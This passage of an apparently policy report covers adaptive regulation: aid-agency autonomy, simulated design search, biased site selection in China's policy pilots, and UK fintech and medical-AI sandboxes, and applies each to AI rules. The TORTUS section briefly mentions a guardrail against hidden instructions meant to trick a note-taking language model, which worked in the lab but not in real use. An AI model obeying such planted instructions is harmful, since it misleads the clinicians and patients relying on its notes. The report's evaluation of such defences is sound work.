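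The study's weakest point is that it covers only nine agencies. Honig ran a separate regression for each, and the table shows how much ratings fall with a ten-point increase in fragility, in standard deviations of that agency's own ratings.

| Agency | Autonomy score | Projects | Fall over ten points of fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | 586 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund | 0.59 | 538 | 0.47 |
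| World Bank | 0.61 | 3,531 | 0.37 |
| GIZ (Germany) | 0.67 | 108 | 0.53 |
| KfW (Germany) | 0.67 | 1,052 | 0.33 |
| JICA (Japan) | 0.67 | 672 | 0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 0.67 | 999 | 0.67 |
| IFAD (United Nations) | 0.68 | 31 | 0.18 |
| DFID (Britain) | 0.80 | 1,795 | 0.02 |

DFID, Britain's aid ministry until 2020, is far more autonomous than the other agencies and shows almost no decline. The other eight show no clear pattern. If each counts equally, the correlation between autonomy and the size of the decline is about 0.1, meaning that more autonomous agencies had slightly larger declines, though some of the eight estimates are very noisy. Honig tested the main result for sensitivity to outliers and stands by it, but a cautious reader might conclude that it largely reflects DFID coping unusually well with fragile states. Autonomy was not assigned at random, and DFID also had a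 seat in the cabinet, stable budgets and strong support in parliament, any of which might have helped.

The sample leaves out the ten least autonomous of the 33 agencies that Honig scored. USAID, which ranked 30th, is missing because it did not give its projects an overall rating.

### Tasks that outsiders cannot check

The study's most useful finding for regulators concerns which tasks benefit from autonomy. In an earlier version, *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2014) found that autonomy helped mainly in work whose results an outsider would struggle to measure. It helped little in building roads, because anyone can count kilometres of road, but more in running a transport system. Similarly, it helped more in managing a region's water than in installing drip irrigation. Honig had to rely on a few such pairs because the official sector codes are crude (vaccination shares one with nursing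 care).

Honig also compared four pairs of similar projects run by USAID and DFID in Liberia and South Africa. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig 2020) reports that the project with more discretion did better in three of the four pairs. The exception was the pair with the easiest task to verify in the more stable country.

In one pair of projects, USAID and DFID each tried to improve town governments in South Africa. USAID's contractors ran training sessions and counted who came. DFID placed advisers in town halls for two or three years and let them set their own goals. DFID's evaluation described mixed results, with some towns having little to show for the money. USAID's project was officially a success because it delivered its sessions. Honig could not find any beneficiaries who remembered the USAID project, though people did remember DFID's. This comparison is one researcher's judgment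 from interviews, but a regulator that compared only the two official reports would have picked the wrong project to copy.

AI rules contain both kinds of task. An outsider can check whether a company published its audit by the deadline, but it is much harder to check whether the auditor asked sensible questions or whether a nurse read an AI draft before approving it. If Honig is right, targets will work well enough for the first task and badly for the other two.

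### Trying many designs or testing a few

Discretion also lets an organisation try more things. Nadel and Pritchett (2016), in *Searching for the Devil in the Details*, asked when quick, rough attempts work better than a randomised trial. Nadel had founded a firm in Peru that tested young job seekers and passed the results to employers. Turnout depended on details that the theory behind the firm did not cover, such as whether advertisements carried the employer's name or the firm's.

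The simulated job agency had six ways of attracting applicants and six ways of screening them, giving 36 possible designs. Two learning strategies started from the same random design and ran for 24 months. In the crawling strategy, the agency ran its current design each month beside one drawn at random from the other 35, and kept whichever placed more people, however small the difference. In the trial strategy, the agency compared its design with one close variant for a year, switched only if the difference was statistically significant, and then did the same with a second variant.

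Across 1,000 simulated worlds, the average design placed 10.2% of people successfully and the best placed 15.7%. Crawling ended with 14.9% placed and the trials with 12.2%. The trials' results also varied more, because an agency that started among bad designs had only two chances to move away from them.

Nadel and Pritchett admit that critics may call the contest rigged, because one side got 24 attempts and the other got two, and because Pritchett co-invented PDIA. They reply that real evaluations test fewer than two versions of a programme on average. They also argue that real programmes are as sensitive to detail as their simulated ones, and cite a study in India in which computer lessons raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations when held after school but lowered them by 0.58 when held during school.

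To see how this might apply to a rule, return to the imaginary clinics. Suppose the review rule has four features with three options each:

- who reads the drafts (a nurse, a pharmacist or a doctor)
- how many they read (all, half or a fifth)
- how the software marks doubtful passages (a highlight, a warning or nothing)
- how soon a clinic must report an error (within a day, a week or a month)

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible rules. A three-arm trial tests three of them. If the health department picked them at random, it would have a 4% chance of including the best rule and a 33% chance of including one of the best ten. If it instead tried one new rule each month for two years, those chances would rise to 27% and 96%.

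But the department also has to recognise a good rule when it tries one. Suppose the usual rule lets through six dangerous errors per thousand messages and a better one lets through three, and the auditor reads 500 messages a month under each. The auditor would expect to find about three errors under the usual rule and one and a half under the better one. With numbers that small, the better rule would look worse in about one month in six and tie in nearly as many. Nadel and Pritchett's crawler has no memory, so one unlucky month would make it drop a rule that had done well for a year. If the auditor compared the two rules over twelve months, the better one would look worse less than 1% of the time.

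The trial is therefore the better choice when the outcome is rare, as serious harm usually is, or when there are only a few plausible designs. It can also do better when the features work independently. The department could then vary all four at once across the clinics and estimate the effect of each option without trying all 81 combinations. In Nadel and Pritchett's simulation, crawling did better in every variation they report, but its advantage shrank when they added noise or made similar designs perform alike. They also cite a simulation of hospitals in which trials did better only when similar designs had similar results and each round supplied many observations.

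The simulation assumes that the best design stays the best for all 24 months, but a new AI model could change which review rule works. That would hurt a year-long trial more than a monthly comparison. The simulation also assumes that the agency can change its design every month without any burden. Real clinics would have to retrain staff each time, and their lawyers would object to a legal duty that changed twelve times a year. Like PDIA, crawling suits a regulator's own forms and routines better than it suits the law.

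### What happened when agencies loosened the rules

Reviews of adaptive aid programmes provide little evidence on whether the approach improves results. In 2019 Niheer Dasandi and three colleagues reviewed the evidence on "thinking and working politically", an approach, closely related to adaptive management, in which aid staff adjust programmes to local politics. They found engaging case studies but few comparisons with conventional programmes. Most of the evidence came from a few well-known successes, written up largely by programme insiders.

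In 2014 DFID tried to give its staff more freedom by replacing much of its rulebook with shorter "Smart Rules" that told them to adapt programmes to local conditions. The evidence on this reform is thin. Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, welcomed it that year, when it was too early to judge how the reform affected projects. The watchdog was worried about a new post, the senior responsible officer, whose holder would answer for each programme. It warned that the reform would disappoint if the post became mainly a way to assign blame.

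Honig thinks that is roughly what happened. A later version of the rules used the phrase "SRO must" 64 times, for duties that included monthly financial forecasts and yearly equipment checks. The officer who was free to use judgment was often also the one who had to account for the equipment. From between 20 and 50 conversations, Honig concluded that field staff used their judgment only slightly more than before, and often declined freedoms the rules allowed because they expected punishment if something went wrong. Honig describes this as an impression, not research, and wishes DFID had piloted the Smart Rules before applying them everywhere.

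### Speed against accountability

An AI regulator faces the same choice when it instructs its inspectors. It can give them a checklist or ask them to judge whether a developer's safety testing is any good. The checklist may be out of date within months, whereas an inspector with discretion can respond the week a product changes. A developer can also satisfy a checklist without being careful, much as USAID's contractors filled their training sessions.

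Inspectors who follow a checklist are much easier to hold to account. Companies and the public can read the checklist, a court can decide whether an inspector followed it, and two firms can check whether they were treated the same. A company that loses its licence because an inspector distrusted its answers has little basis for an appeal, and legislators have just as little to examine when an inspector is too lenient.

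Honig would start by trusting staff, arguing that most people in aid agencies want what the agency wants. That is a reasonable assumption about an adviser in a South African town hall, but a riskier one about an inspector examining a company with a great deal of money at stake. The company controls most of the evidence and may be the inspector's next employer. Honig accepts that field staff can be captured, but aid projects are weak evidence of how often regulators would be.

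In a review of Honig's book, Pritchett distinguishes accountability through accounting, which relies on counts, from accountability through an account, in which people explain what they did to those they answer to. A regulator could use the second kind by having inspectors write down their reasons whenever they depart from the checklist, and having a separate office read a random sample of these explanations a year later. This would slow inspectors down a little. If they came to expect blame for every decision that turned out badly, they would probably go back to the checklist, as DFID's officers seem to have done.

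Honig also suggests giving work that can be counted and work that requires judgment to different people, because staff find it hard to switch between the two kinds of supervision. In an AI regulator, one team could check that companies report accidents on time, and another could decide whether the companies' explanations are credible. The first team would be accountable for its numbers and the second for its reasons.

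## China's policy pilots since 1980

China's central government has piloted hundreds of policies since 1980, from carbon trading to crop insurance. Wang and Yang (2025) studied these pilots in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They concluded that the conditions in most pilots favoured success, and that the government did not fully allow for this when it decided which policies to adopt.

### How a pilot runs

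The method is older than China's economic reforms. In the 1940s the Communist Party could not manage land reform everywhere at once, so it went region by region and adapted the policy along the way. In the 1980s and 1990s Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, who led the economic reforms, made it a core principle to try a policy locally before adopting it nationally.

A pilot usually starts when a ministry publishes general guidelines for a policy it wants to try in a few places, called *shidian* (experimental points). The ministry normally picks provinces, and each province picks cities or counties. The central government invited local governments to volunteer in a little under half of the pilots that Wang and Yang studied, and assigned the sites in the rest. Each site then publishes its own action plan, and the ministry may add more sites in later waves. The average pilot had more than two waves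 and lasted 2.25 years.

If the ministry judges the pilot a success, it names some of the sites as demonstration zones for other places to learn from, and the central government issues a document that makes the policy national. Officials call this going "from point to surface". If the pilot disappoints, the ministry usually stops adding sites and seldom announces a cancellation. Carbon trading went from seven cities and provinces in 2011 to the whole country in 2021. A scheme to insure farmers against catastrophes began in 2017, reached 14 provinces in two waves, and then stopped expanding.

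### Heilmann's case for tinkering

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann argues that pilots like these drove China's reforms. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he calls the system "experimentation under hierarchy", in which local officials try out policies and senior leaders decide which ones to keep and spread. This let a rigid bureaucracy change a great deal, even against strong political opposition, without imposing untested ideas on the whole country.

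State-owned industry is the hardest test of the argument for policy pilots. According to Heilmann's *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), Chinese leaders understood by the mid-1980s that they had to reform state firms, the bureaucracy and welfare together. Their trials of combined reform stalled early, and the firms' debts kept growing. But officials learned what reform would cost and which approaches to avoid, and they used that knowledge when the Soviet collapse, the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization each forced them to act. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann accepts that the tinkering up to the mid-1990s left the state firms' privileges intact and that an economist might call it wasteful.

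That argument is difficult to check. Heilmann points out that nobody can observe policy learning while it happens, so analysts infer it later from how policy changed. A government that reforms in a crisis after a decade of trials may have learned from the trials or run out of alternatives.

Heilmann finds that pilots worked in sectors where political elites could gain from new private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods such as health care. He thinks those would have needed active supervision by the public and strict enforcement by the central government. He also finds strong learning in foreign trade but very little in fighting corruption. The finance teams in CABRI's programme also got furthest with reforms that gave other officials something they wanted.

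*Evaluating Experimental Policymaking*, a study of China's rural health insurance from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, suggests that pilots may help a government carry out several interlocking reforms even where local capacity is weak and uneven. But the government has to manage the feedback, coordinate policies and build capacity, which weak governments find hard.

AI safety probably has more in common with health care than with foreign trade. A company knows what it gains from permission to sell a product, but people may never learn that a safety rule protected them. Officials can therefore expect firms to welcome pilots of looser rules and complain about pilots of stricter ones.

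### What 633 pilots had in common

Wang and Yang give the detailed evidence in their 2021 working paper, and their 2025 article reports the same three findings. They collected nearly every government document from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned experimental points or experimental zones. Local governments issued 15,413 of the 19,812 documents. From these they identified 633 pilots started by 98 central ministries and commissions. New pilots averaged fewer than ten a year in the 1980s and 1990s, peaked at 76 in 2013, and had fallen by nearly half by 2020. The collection omits local trials that the central government never endorsed.

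Wang and Yang found that the places chosen for a pilot had higher income per person than the places left out in 80.7% of pilots, where random selection would give about half. They used income figures from the year before each pilot and compared cities and counties only with others in the same province. They also divided each income gap by its standard error to test whether the sites were representative. By this test, about half of the pilots had unrepresentative sites, compared with the one in ten expected by chance.

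The table shows the 594 pilots meant for possible national use.

| Kind of pilot | Number | Average score | Share with representative sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some or all sites volunteered | 270 | 3.01 | 36% |
| Centre assigned the sites | 324 | 2.53 | 61% |
| Sites were provinces | 198 | 1.11 | 72% |
| Sites were cities | 260 | 4.30 | 29% |
| Sites were counties | 136 | 1.55 | 57% |
| One ministry in charge | 451 | 2.65 | 52% |
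| Several ministries in charge | 143 | 2.84 | 37% |

Local leaders' ambition explains part of the bias. Leaders who took part in successful pilots had a 22% higher chance of promotion, while those in failed pilots were no more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more pilots when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. Patronage also contributed. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry gave that province 29% more pilots. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to these two motives. Cities with recent protests were also less likely to get a pilot, probably because the central government wanted to avoid trouble.

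The rest of the bias may arise because richer places have better administrators, so a ministry might reasonably send its most complicated trials there. Wang and Yang reject this explanation, saying that simpler pilots were slightly more skewed, but the table in their working paper shows the opposite, with a higher score for pilots that involved several ministries. Administrative capacity may therefore explain some of the bias that politics does not, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. When Wang and Yang simulated the best choice of sites for a government that relied entirely on its own prior beliefs, fewer than 5% of the designs had a score above 1.

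Wang and Yang found that counties put extra effort into pilots. They matched each pilot to one of six areas of county spending, such as infrastructure or agriculture. They compared spending in that area with the county's other spending and with the same area in other counties, before and after the pilot began. Each additional pilot raised spending in its area by about 5%, and by more where the local leader had better prospects of promotion. When the policy later went national, counties that had not been in the pilot did not raise their spending.

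Five per cent is a small sum for rescuing a bad policy. It is better read as a sign of effort that budgets mostly don't record, such as a mayor's weekly phone calls. Wang and Yang also found that ambitious leaders wrote pilot plans that differed more from their colleagues' plans. This evidence is weaker because the average plan scored 0.98 for similarity to its closest match, where 1 means identical.

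A government could correct for both biases by discounting the results, but Wang and Yang found that Beijing did not fully do so. They looked for lucky events that helped a pilot site and had nothing to do with the policy. Counties earn money by converting farmland for development, and how much they earn depends partly on their terrain and on national interest rates. If a windfall of this kind doubled a pilot county's land revenue in a year, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. Wang and Yang also looked at changes of leader. If the new leader's career incentive was one standard deviation stronger than the old one's, the policy's chances rose by 7.1 points.

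These tests do not quite prove that officials were naive, because a ministry that couldn't see a windfall would be misled by it even if it discounted pilot results sensibly on average. But the government could have found out, since the party appoints local leaders and counties report their land revenue. Wang and Yang also found that pilots with unrepresentative sites were more likely to lead to national policies.

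After rollout, a policy's effect on growth in income per person was 74% smaller outside the pilot sites than it had been in them. Some of that drop would happen even if the sites were perfectly representative and local officials made no extra effort, because ministries adopt the pilots that did well, and some of those were lucky. But luck does not explain why the drop was larger in some places than in others. A county one standard deviation less similar to the pilot sites in income and public finances grew about 0.6 percentage points a year less after rollout, compared with average growth of about 8%. There was a similar pattern for leaders' ambition, but it was much weaker and disappeared when Wang and Yang compared counties under the same policy.

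Wang and Yang describe this as a form of regulatory capture that works through information. A ministry that sees mostly rich places run by ambitious mayors will tend to choose policies that suit them, and the gap between rich and poor regions will grow.

None of this shows that China would have done better without pilots, a question Wang and Yang leave open. The central government had thought all the completed pilots promising, but about 46% of them did not become national policy, so the trials presumably prevented some mistakes. Wang and Yang also cite research that found the same biases in an American energy-saving programme, but other research found little bias among the US states that lead in new policies.

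### How a biased pilot picks the wrong policy

If a policy gained 10 points in rich places and nothing in poor ones, a pilot with nine rich sites out of ten would show an average gain of 9 points. If only half the country were rich, the national gain would be 5. A second policy that gained 6 points everywhere would look worse in the same pilot but do better nationally.

| | Rich places | Poor places | Pilot reports | Nation gets |
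|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Second policy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second policy is better for the country but does worse in the trial. Extra effort makes the comparison less accurate if it favours one policy. If ambitious mayors add 3 points to the first policy's result during the trial, that result rises from 9 to 12, but the policy's national effect is still 5.

A ministry could correct for the choice of sites by averaging the rich and poor results separately and weighting each by its share of the country, which gives the correct 5. But the poor average would come from a single site, and if all ten sites had been rich, there would be no poor result to weight. The ministry can't correct for effort this way, because it doesn't know that the mayors' effort added 3 points.

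Between 2003 and 2013, a pilot gave more than 1,100 counties the right to deal directly with their province on budgets, bypassing the city in between. The early counties were much richer than the rest, and later waves brought in poorer ones. Wang and Yang estimate that richer counties grew faster as a result and poorer ones did worse. If the pilot had stopped after the first two years, the results would have looked excellent, but Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no net effect. The government ended the pilot in 2015 without extending it to the whole country.

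### What to ask of an AI trial

Firms that volunteer for lighter checks on AI will mostly be well-run ones. If the trial is of a stricter rule, such volunteers will make the rule look cheaper than it would be for a small company with no compliance staff. An evaluator can check for this by comparing participants with other firms on facts known before the trial, such as size, past complaints and accidents, much as Wang and Yang compared incomes.

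Trial sites may get more attention than sites will after a wider rollout. Suppose ten inspectors supervise the forty imaginary clinics during their trial. If the same ten later cover all 400, each clinic gets a tenth of the attention. The vendor may also send its best engineers to the trial clinics, since a good result there opens up the whole market. An evaluator who records the hours that inspectors and engineers spend at each site can at least check whether anyone has budgeted for the same hours afterwards.

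The best evidence of whether officials discounted a trial's result is a written forecast, made before the decision, of how the rule will work for firms that stayed out of the trial. If the forecast repeats the trial's result, they did not discount it. It also helps to know whether the officials who judged the trial would have suffered from a bad result. In China, local leaders gained from success and got nothing from failure, and the head of a new AI office who has announced a flagship trial may be in the same position.

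Choosing pilot sites by lottery would remove the first bias. Assigning them from above is only a partial remedy. Assigned sites in China were more representative than volunteers, but favouritism towards ministers' former provinces operated almost entirely through assignment. Ranchordás argues for better design in legal experiments generally. Without it, officials can't tell whether the new rule caused the change they measured, or whether the same change would occur elsewhere.

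A lottery may select reluctant participants who run the trial badly, and Wang and Yang suggest that letting ambitious leaders compete for pilots may be one way Beijing gets local officials to make an effort at all. They want future research to look for incentives that keep effort high without concentrating it in the trial. In the meantime, they propose adjusting pilot results by what is known about the sites and their leaders. A regulator could also record how much its own past pilot results shrank after rollout and use that as a rough discount on new ones. Using China's 74% would be a mistake, because it is an average for economic growth and a poor guide to wrong doses in clinics. Training may help officials use such corrections. Wang and Yang cite a 2021 study by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, which found that teaching policymakers about causal inference made them ask for causal evidence more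 often and respond to it more.

### How far China's AI rules come from local trials

Local trials have become a less certain route to national policy since Heilmann described them. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas began with local governments, and nearly a quarter of those eventually became national pilots or directives. After 2013, however, central directives spread to nearly three times as many cities as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy them word for word. Local innovation no longer improved an official's chances of promotion, and officials did better by complying quickly. Luo and colleagues estimate that the resulting mismatch between industrial policies and local conditions, such as wind farms in provinces with little wind, reduced output by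 about 400 billion yuan.

Local governments have done much of the early work on AI, mostly to promote the industry. Shenzhen passed the country's first special law on the AI industry in 2022. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022), the law lets companies test low-risk products that have no national or local standard yet, if the products meet advanced international standards. Shanghai followed with the first such law at provincial level, and Fudan University lists two AI pilot zones there that central ministries backed. Central agencies, by contrast, issued the main binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI between 2022 and 2023. They titled the generative AI rules "interim measures", which suggests that they expected to revise them.

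Wayne Wei Wang (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Hong Kong, describes China's approach to regulating AI as a mixture of local experiments, rules for particular sectors and gradual national standards. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, agrees that local governments have played a pivotal role, but adds that technology companies increasingly act as co-regulators and exploit differences between localities for their own benefit. If Wu is right, China's AI pilots may be open to ordinary capture by industry as well as capture through information.

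China's local AI trials have not yet led to a national AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI only in general terms. Meanwhile, cities have continued to legislate. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October article in the state news magazine *Outlook*, covers Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Guangzhou and Xiamen, and presents local laws as exploratory steps toward national rules on AI safety.

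Like Shenzhen and Shanghai, those six cities are all in the prosperous coastal east. That may not distort a rule for AI developers, many of whom are based there, but it is more worrying for rules about how hospitals or schools use AI. A county hospital in the interior may have nobody who can check the software's recommendations. Adding a few inland counties to the trials before the national draft appears would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the rules work there.

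## Britain's regulatory sandboxes for finance and medical AI

China's pilots tested policies on whole cities and counties, but a regulatory sandbox usually works with one firm and one product at a time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened the first sandbox in June 2016, and more than fifty countries have since set up their own. In 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened one for medical AI. The FCA mostly helps firms bring new products to market, while the MHRA uses firms' products to find out where its own rules are unclear.

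### From application to exit report

Take an imaginary start-up whose software moves customers' savings each month to whichever bank pays the most interest. The firm would probably need the FCA's authorisation before it signed up a single customer, and investors might hold back until it had one. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the route it could take:

1. The start-up fills in an online form about its product and its testing plan. Within two or three weeks, the sandbox team decides whether the application goes further. Unsuccessful firms get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.
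2. A panel of senior FCA officials considers the application, which usually takes eight to twelve weeks.
3. The FCA assigns the firm a case officer, who spends about four weeks helping it prepare the test.
4. The start-up applies separately for restricted authorisation, which lets it offer the product only as agreed for the test.
5. It tests the product, normally for about six months.
6. Within three months of finishing, it sends the FCA a final report. If the test went well, it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

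That adds up to about a year, not counting the wait for authorisation. Some firms need less. The FCA also offers informal steers, individual guidance and waivers, so the sandbox helps many participants understand the existing rules more than it exempts them from those rules.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five tests. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready to test and need the help. To be ready, the start-up would have to show how it would protect its customers and compensate them if their savings were lost. The FCA does not itself insure customers against losses from a test, so much of their protection depends on the firm's plan and on how well the FCA's staff judged it.

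A large compliance department counts against an applicant to the FCA sandbox, because such a firm can probably manage alone. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports that most firms in an early survey of participants found the authorisation process daunting. The law firm CMS reports in *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* that the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants.

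### What the sandbox did for fundraising

The best quantitative study asks whether the sandbox helped firms raise money, which was one of the FCA's stated aims. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, followed 56 firms from the first five rounds of the sandbox, quarter by quarter, from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants in those rounds, and a simple comparison of accepted firms with others would mostly have shown that the FCA picked promising ones. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later, since the FCA had judged both groups good enough. Their basic equation was:

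log(1 + money raised) = firm's baseline + quarter's baseline + β × (1 if the firm has entered, otherwise 0)

Here β is the effect of entry. As a check, they compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, industry and location.

| Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Later entrants | About 15% more |
| Money raised | Similar outside firms | About 15% more |
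| Chance of raising money in a given quarter | Later entrants | Up 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1% |
| Chance of a new patent in a given quarter | Same firms before entry | 1.6%, up from 0.8% |
| Still operating in early 2022 | Similar outside firms | About 75%, against 60% |

The 15% increase is worth about $700,000 at the average deal size, but it is less reliable than it looks because it depends partly on the units used. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the equation adds one to every amount. The same data would therefore give a different percentage in dollars than in millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues also tried models that handle the zeros differently and still found an increase, so the effect does seem to be positive. The chance of raising money is easier to interpret. If each quarter were independent of the last, an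 extra 3.1 percentage points per quarter would lift a firm's chance of raising money at least once in two years from about 40% to about 54%.

The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. It was larger for small and young firms, and about half as large where the chief executive had a background in law or finance. Firms also raised more from foreign and first-time investors, who know the least about them. This pattern held when Cornelli and colleagues compared different investors in the same firm in the same quarter, which makes it harder to argue that firms entered when their prospects were already improving. They argue that the FCA's supervision reassures investors who can't easily check a firm for themselves, and that the case officer saves the firm legal costs.

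Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry was still not random, since a firm may apply just as it is getting ready to launch, when it would have raised money anyway. The survival figures are weaker evidence because they compare sandbox firms with outside firms of the same age and industry that had not passed the FCA's tests of innovation and readiness. The FCA (2026) estimates that about 71% of all firms that have used the sandbox were still active in September 2026, but that figure has no comparison group. A firm can also remain active after dropping the product it tested, and the FCA is now looking into how often that happened.

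A second study, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found benefits that reached beyond the participating firms.

### Customers and the regulator's own learning

The money a firm raises reflects what investors expect it to earn. Investors might gladly fund the imaginary start-up even if it made its profit by steering savers into accounts with hidden penalties. The FCA tells firms not to apply in search of its endorsement, but some investors probably treat acceptance as one. If so, part of the funding effect comes from the FCA's reputation rather than the product.

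There is little evidence on how the sandbox has affected customers, as the sandbox critic Hilary Allen has complained. Cornelli and colleagues thought it too early to measure the effect on consumers or competition. A useful study would compare complaints, losses and compensation at former sandbox firms with those at other firms that the FCA authorised in the same year. The FCA is better placed than outsiders to do this, since it holds the firms' final reports and promises applicants confidentiality.

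In 2026 the FCA invited firms that planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, to test its proposed requirements in practice. It could still change those requirements in response to what the tests showed. The FCA describes the results as evidence for its policy work but has not identified a requirement that it changed because of them. The number of such changes would be a fairer measure of what the FCA learned than the number of launches, though the FCA might have made some of those changes after an ordinary consultation.

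### AI firms and their suppliers

AI is now the most common technology in applications to the FCA's sandbox and its advice scheme, Innovation Pathways. It featured in 37% of applications in 2026, up from 31% in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of all proposals involved retail customers, and about 70% of applications came from firms no more than two years old. The FCA (2026) also reported a 49% rise in applications over the previous year.

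The FCA runs two further schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still exploring what AI can do, and the chip company Nvidia supplies its computing power and software. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system in the real market. *FS25/5* (2025) records 67 responses to the FCA's consultation on AI Live Testing before its launch. The first group of firms joined in late 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) lists eight firms in the second group, which began testing in April 2026. According to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026), these firms are testing AI for investment support, credit-score advice, money laundering checks, and payments that AI agents make for customers. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first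 quarter of 2027.

Many of these are large firms whose compliance departments would count against them in the original sandbox. Including them makes sense if the aim is to learn about systems that millions of people will use. It also gives big banks an early say in what the FCA comes to regard as good practice. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, has taken part in both rounds.

Suppliers pose a less obvious risk of regulatory capture. Suppose a bank tests a customer assistant that runs on an outside AI company's model. The bank agrees the testing plan and answers to the FCA, but the AI company knows how the model was trained, where it fails and when the next version will replace it. If most of the products in the tests ran on two or three companies' models, the FCA could be open to capture by firms that never applied to take part. Nvidia's position is different, since it sells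 hardware and gains from almost any growth in AI.

Participants work to an agreed plan and remain bound by the FCA's ordinary rules, whoever built their models. The FCA also brought in Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, to give participants technical support. That makes the FCA less dependent on what participants and their suppliers tell it, although Advai sells assurance and would profit if more firms had to buy it. These safeguards put few duties on the model's developer. It would take little extra work for participants to record which model version they used and repeat part of the test on a rival's model.

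Nothing published so far shows that suppliers have captured the FCA. When it announced the first group, the FCA noted that it had already told the Prime Minister it would avoid additional rules for AI and rely on existing ones. That commitment is a more immediate limit on what it can learn. Live testing can still show how to apply the existing rules, but it would be awkward for the FCA if the tests suggested that those rules were inadequate.

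### The AI Airlock

The MHRA organises its sandbox, the AI Airlock, around problems with the rules. British law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, but that law developed around devices that stay the same after approval. After a pilot with four products, the MHRA ran a second phase from April 2025 to May 2026. It received 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from small or very small companies, and chose seven products that fitted three problems it wanted to investigate.

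The table draws on the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | What it does | Question | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from doctors' consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Notes often strayed beyond the product's stated purpose |
| Nu & Aegis (Numan) | Supports and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Features that are harmless alone can add up to one |
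| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises patients' hospital stays at discharge | How should its makers monitor and update it? | The measures used for monitoring can also decide whether an update goes ahead |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How do you monitor a tool for rare diseases? | With few patients and uncertain diagnoses, it is hard to say when performance has really dropped |
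| DeepX AI | Triages possible skin cancers | How do you detect bias across skin tones? | A good average can hide poor results for one group |
| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses slides of bowel tumours | How should one measure accuracy, and which updates need a new review? | A better version kept the same purpose and risk, but guidance did not clearly classify the change |
| Octopath | Looks for cancer on tissue slides | What is the right standard for such a tool? | It found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, many apparently real |

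Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler had technical tests. The MHRA examined the other four in workshops, where regulators, doctors, patients' representatives and developers talked through scenarios. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and kept the product out of decisions about patients. This makes the Airlock much safer than a sandbox with live customers, but it could not show whether any product harmed or helped anyone. The companies also produced most of the evidence on their own products, using test plans they had written with the MHRA.

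TORTUS produced the most striking results. Its note-taking tool is supposed to record what the doctor and patient said, but a language model may add a diagnosis that nobody made. About 39% of real-world notes contained possible out-of-scope material of this kind without active guardrails (software that checks or limits what the model writes), compared with about 20% with them.

The company tested two safety mechanisms. One, called the Shell, removes text the model made up, and it worked both in the laboratory and on real consultations. The other, the Context Guardrail, defends against people who try to trick the model with hidden instructions. It worked well in the laboratory but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to trick the model. The Shell therefore probably caused the drop from 39% to 20%, though the MHRA does not say so. A regulator that had seen only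 the laboratory results would have overestimated the Context Guardrail's benefit to ordinary patients.

TORTUS also scored 0.989 for precision, or roughly one error in ninety. Doctors in the discussions said they could not guarantee better than 99% accuracy in their own notes, so this rate may be respectable. But workshop participants worried that people check a reliable product less carefully over time, as the nurses in the imaginary clinics did under the blueprint law. The MHRA suggests that makers watch for this after launch, and participants proposed tracking how long users spend on each review and how much they edit.

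Safe Summarisation came closest to small-scale adaptive regulation. Its team wrote a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates a maker expects to make, the evidence each will need, and how to reverse one that goes wrong. If a regulator agrees to the plan beforehand, the maker can make those updates without a full new review. The team's plan covered changes to the underlying language model, because Airlock companies reported that an outside supplier's model can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. The team continuously measures made-up content and missing information, and an update that fails these checks cannot go ahead. The plan still requires doctors to check the scoring, since the MHRA concluded that using one language model to grade another is not enough by itself.

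### What the Airlock changed

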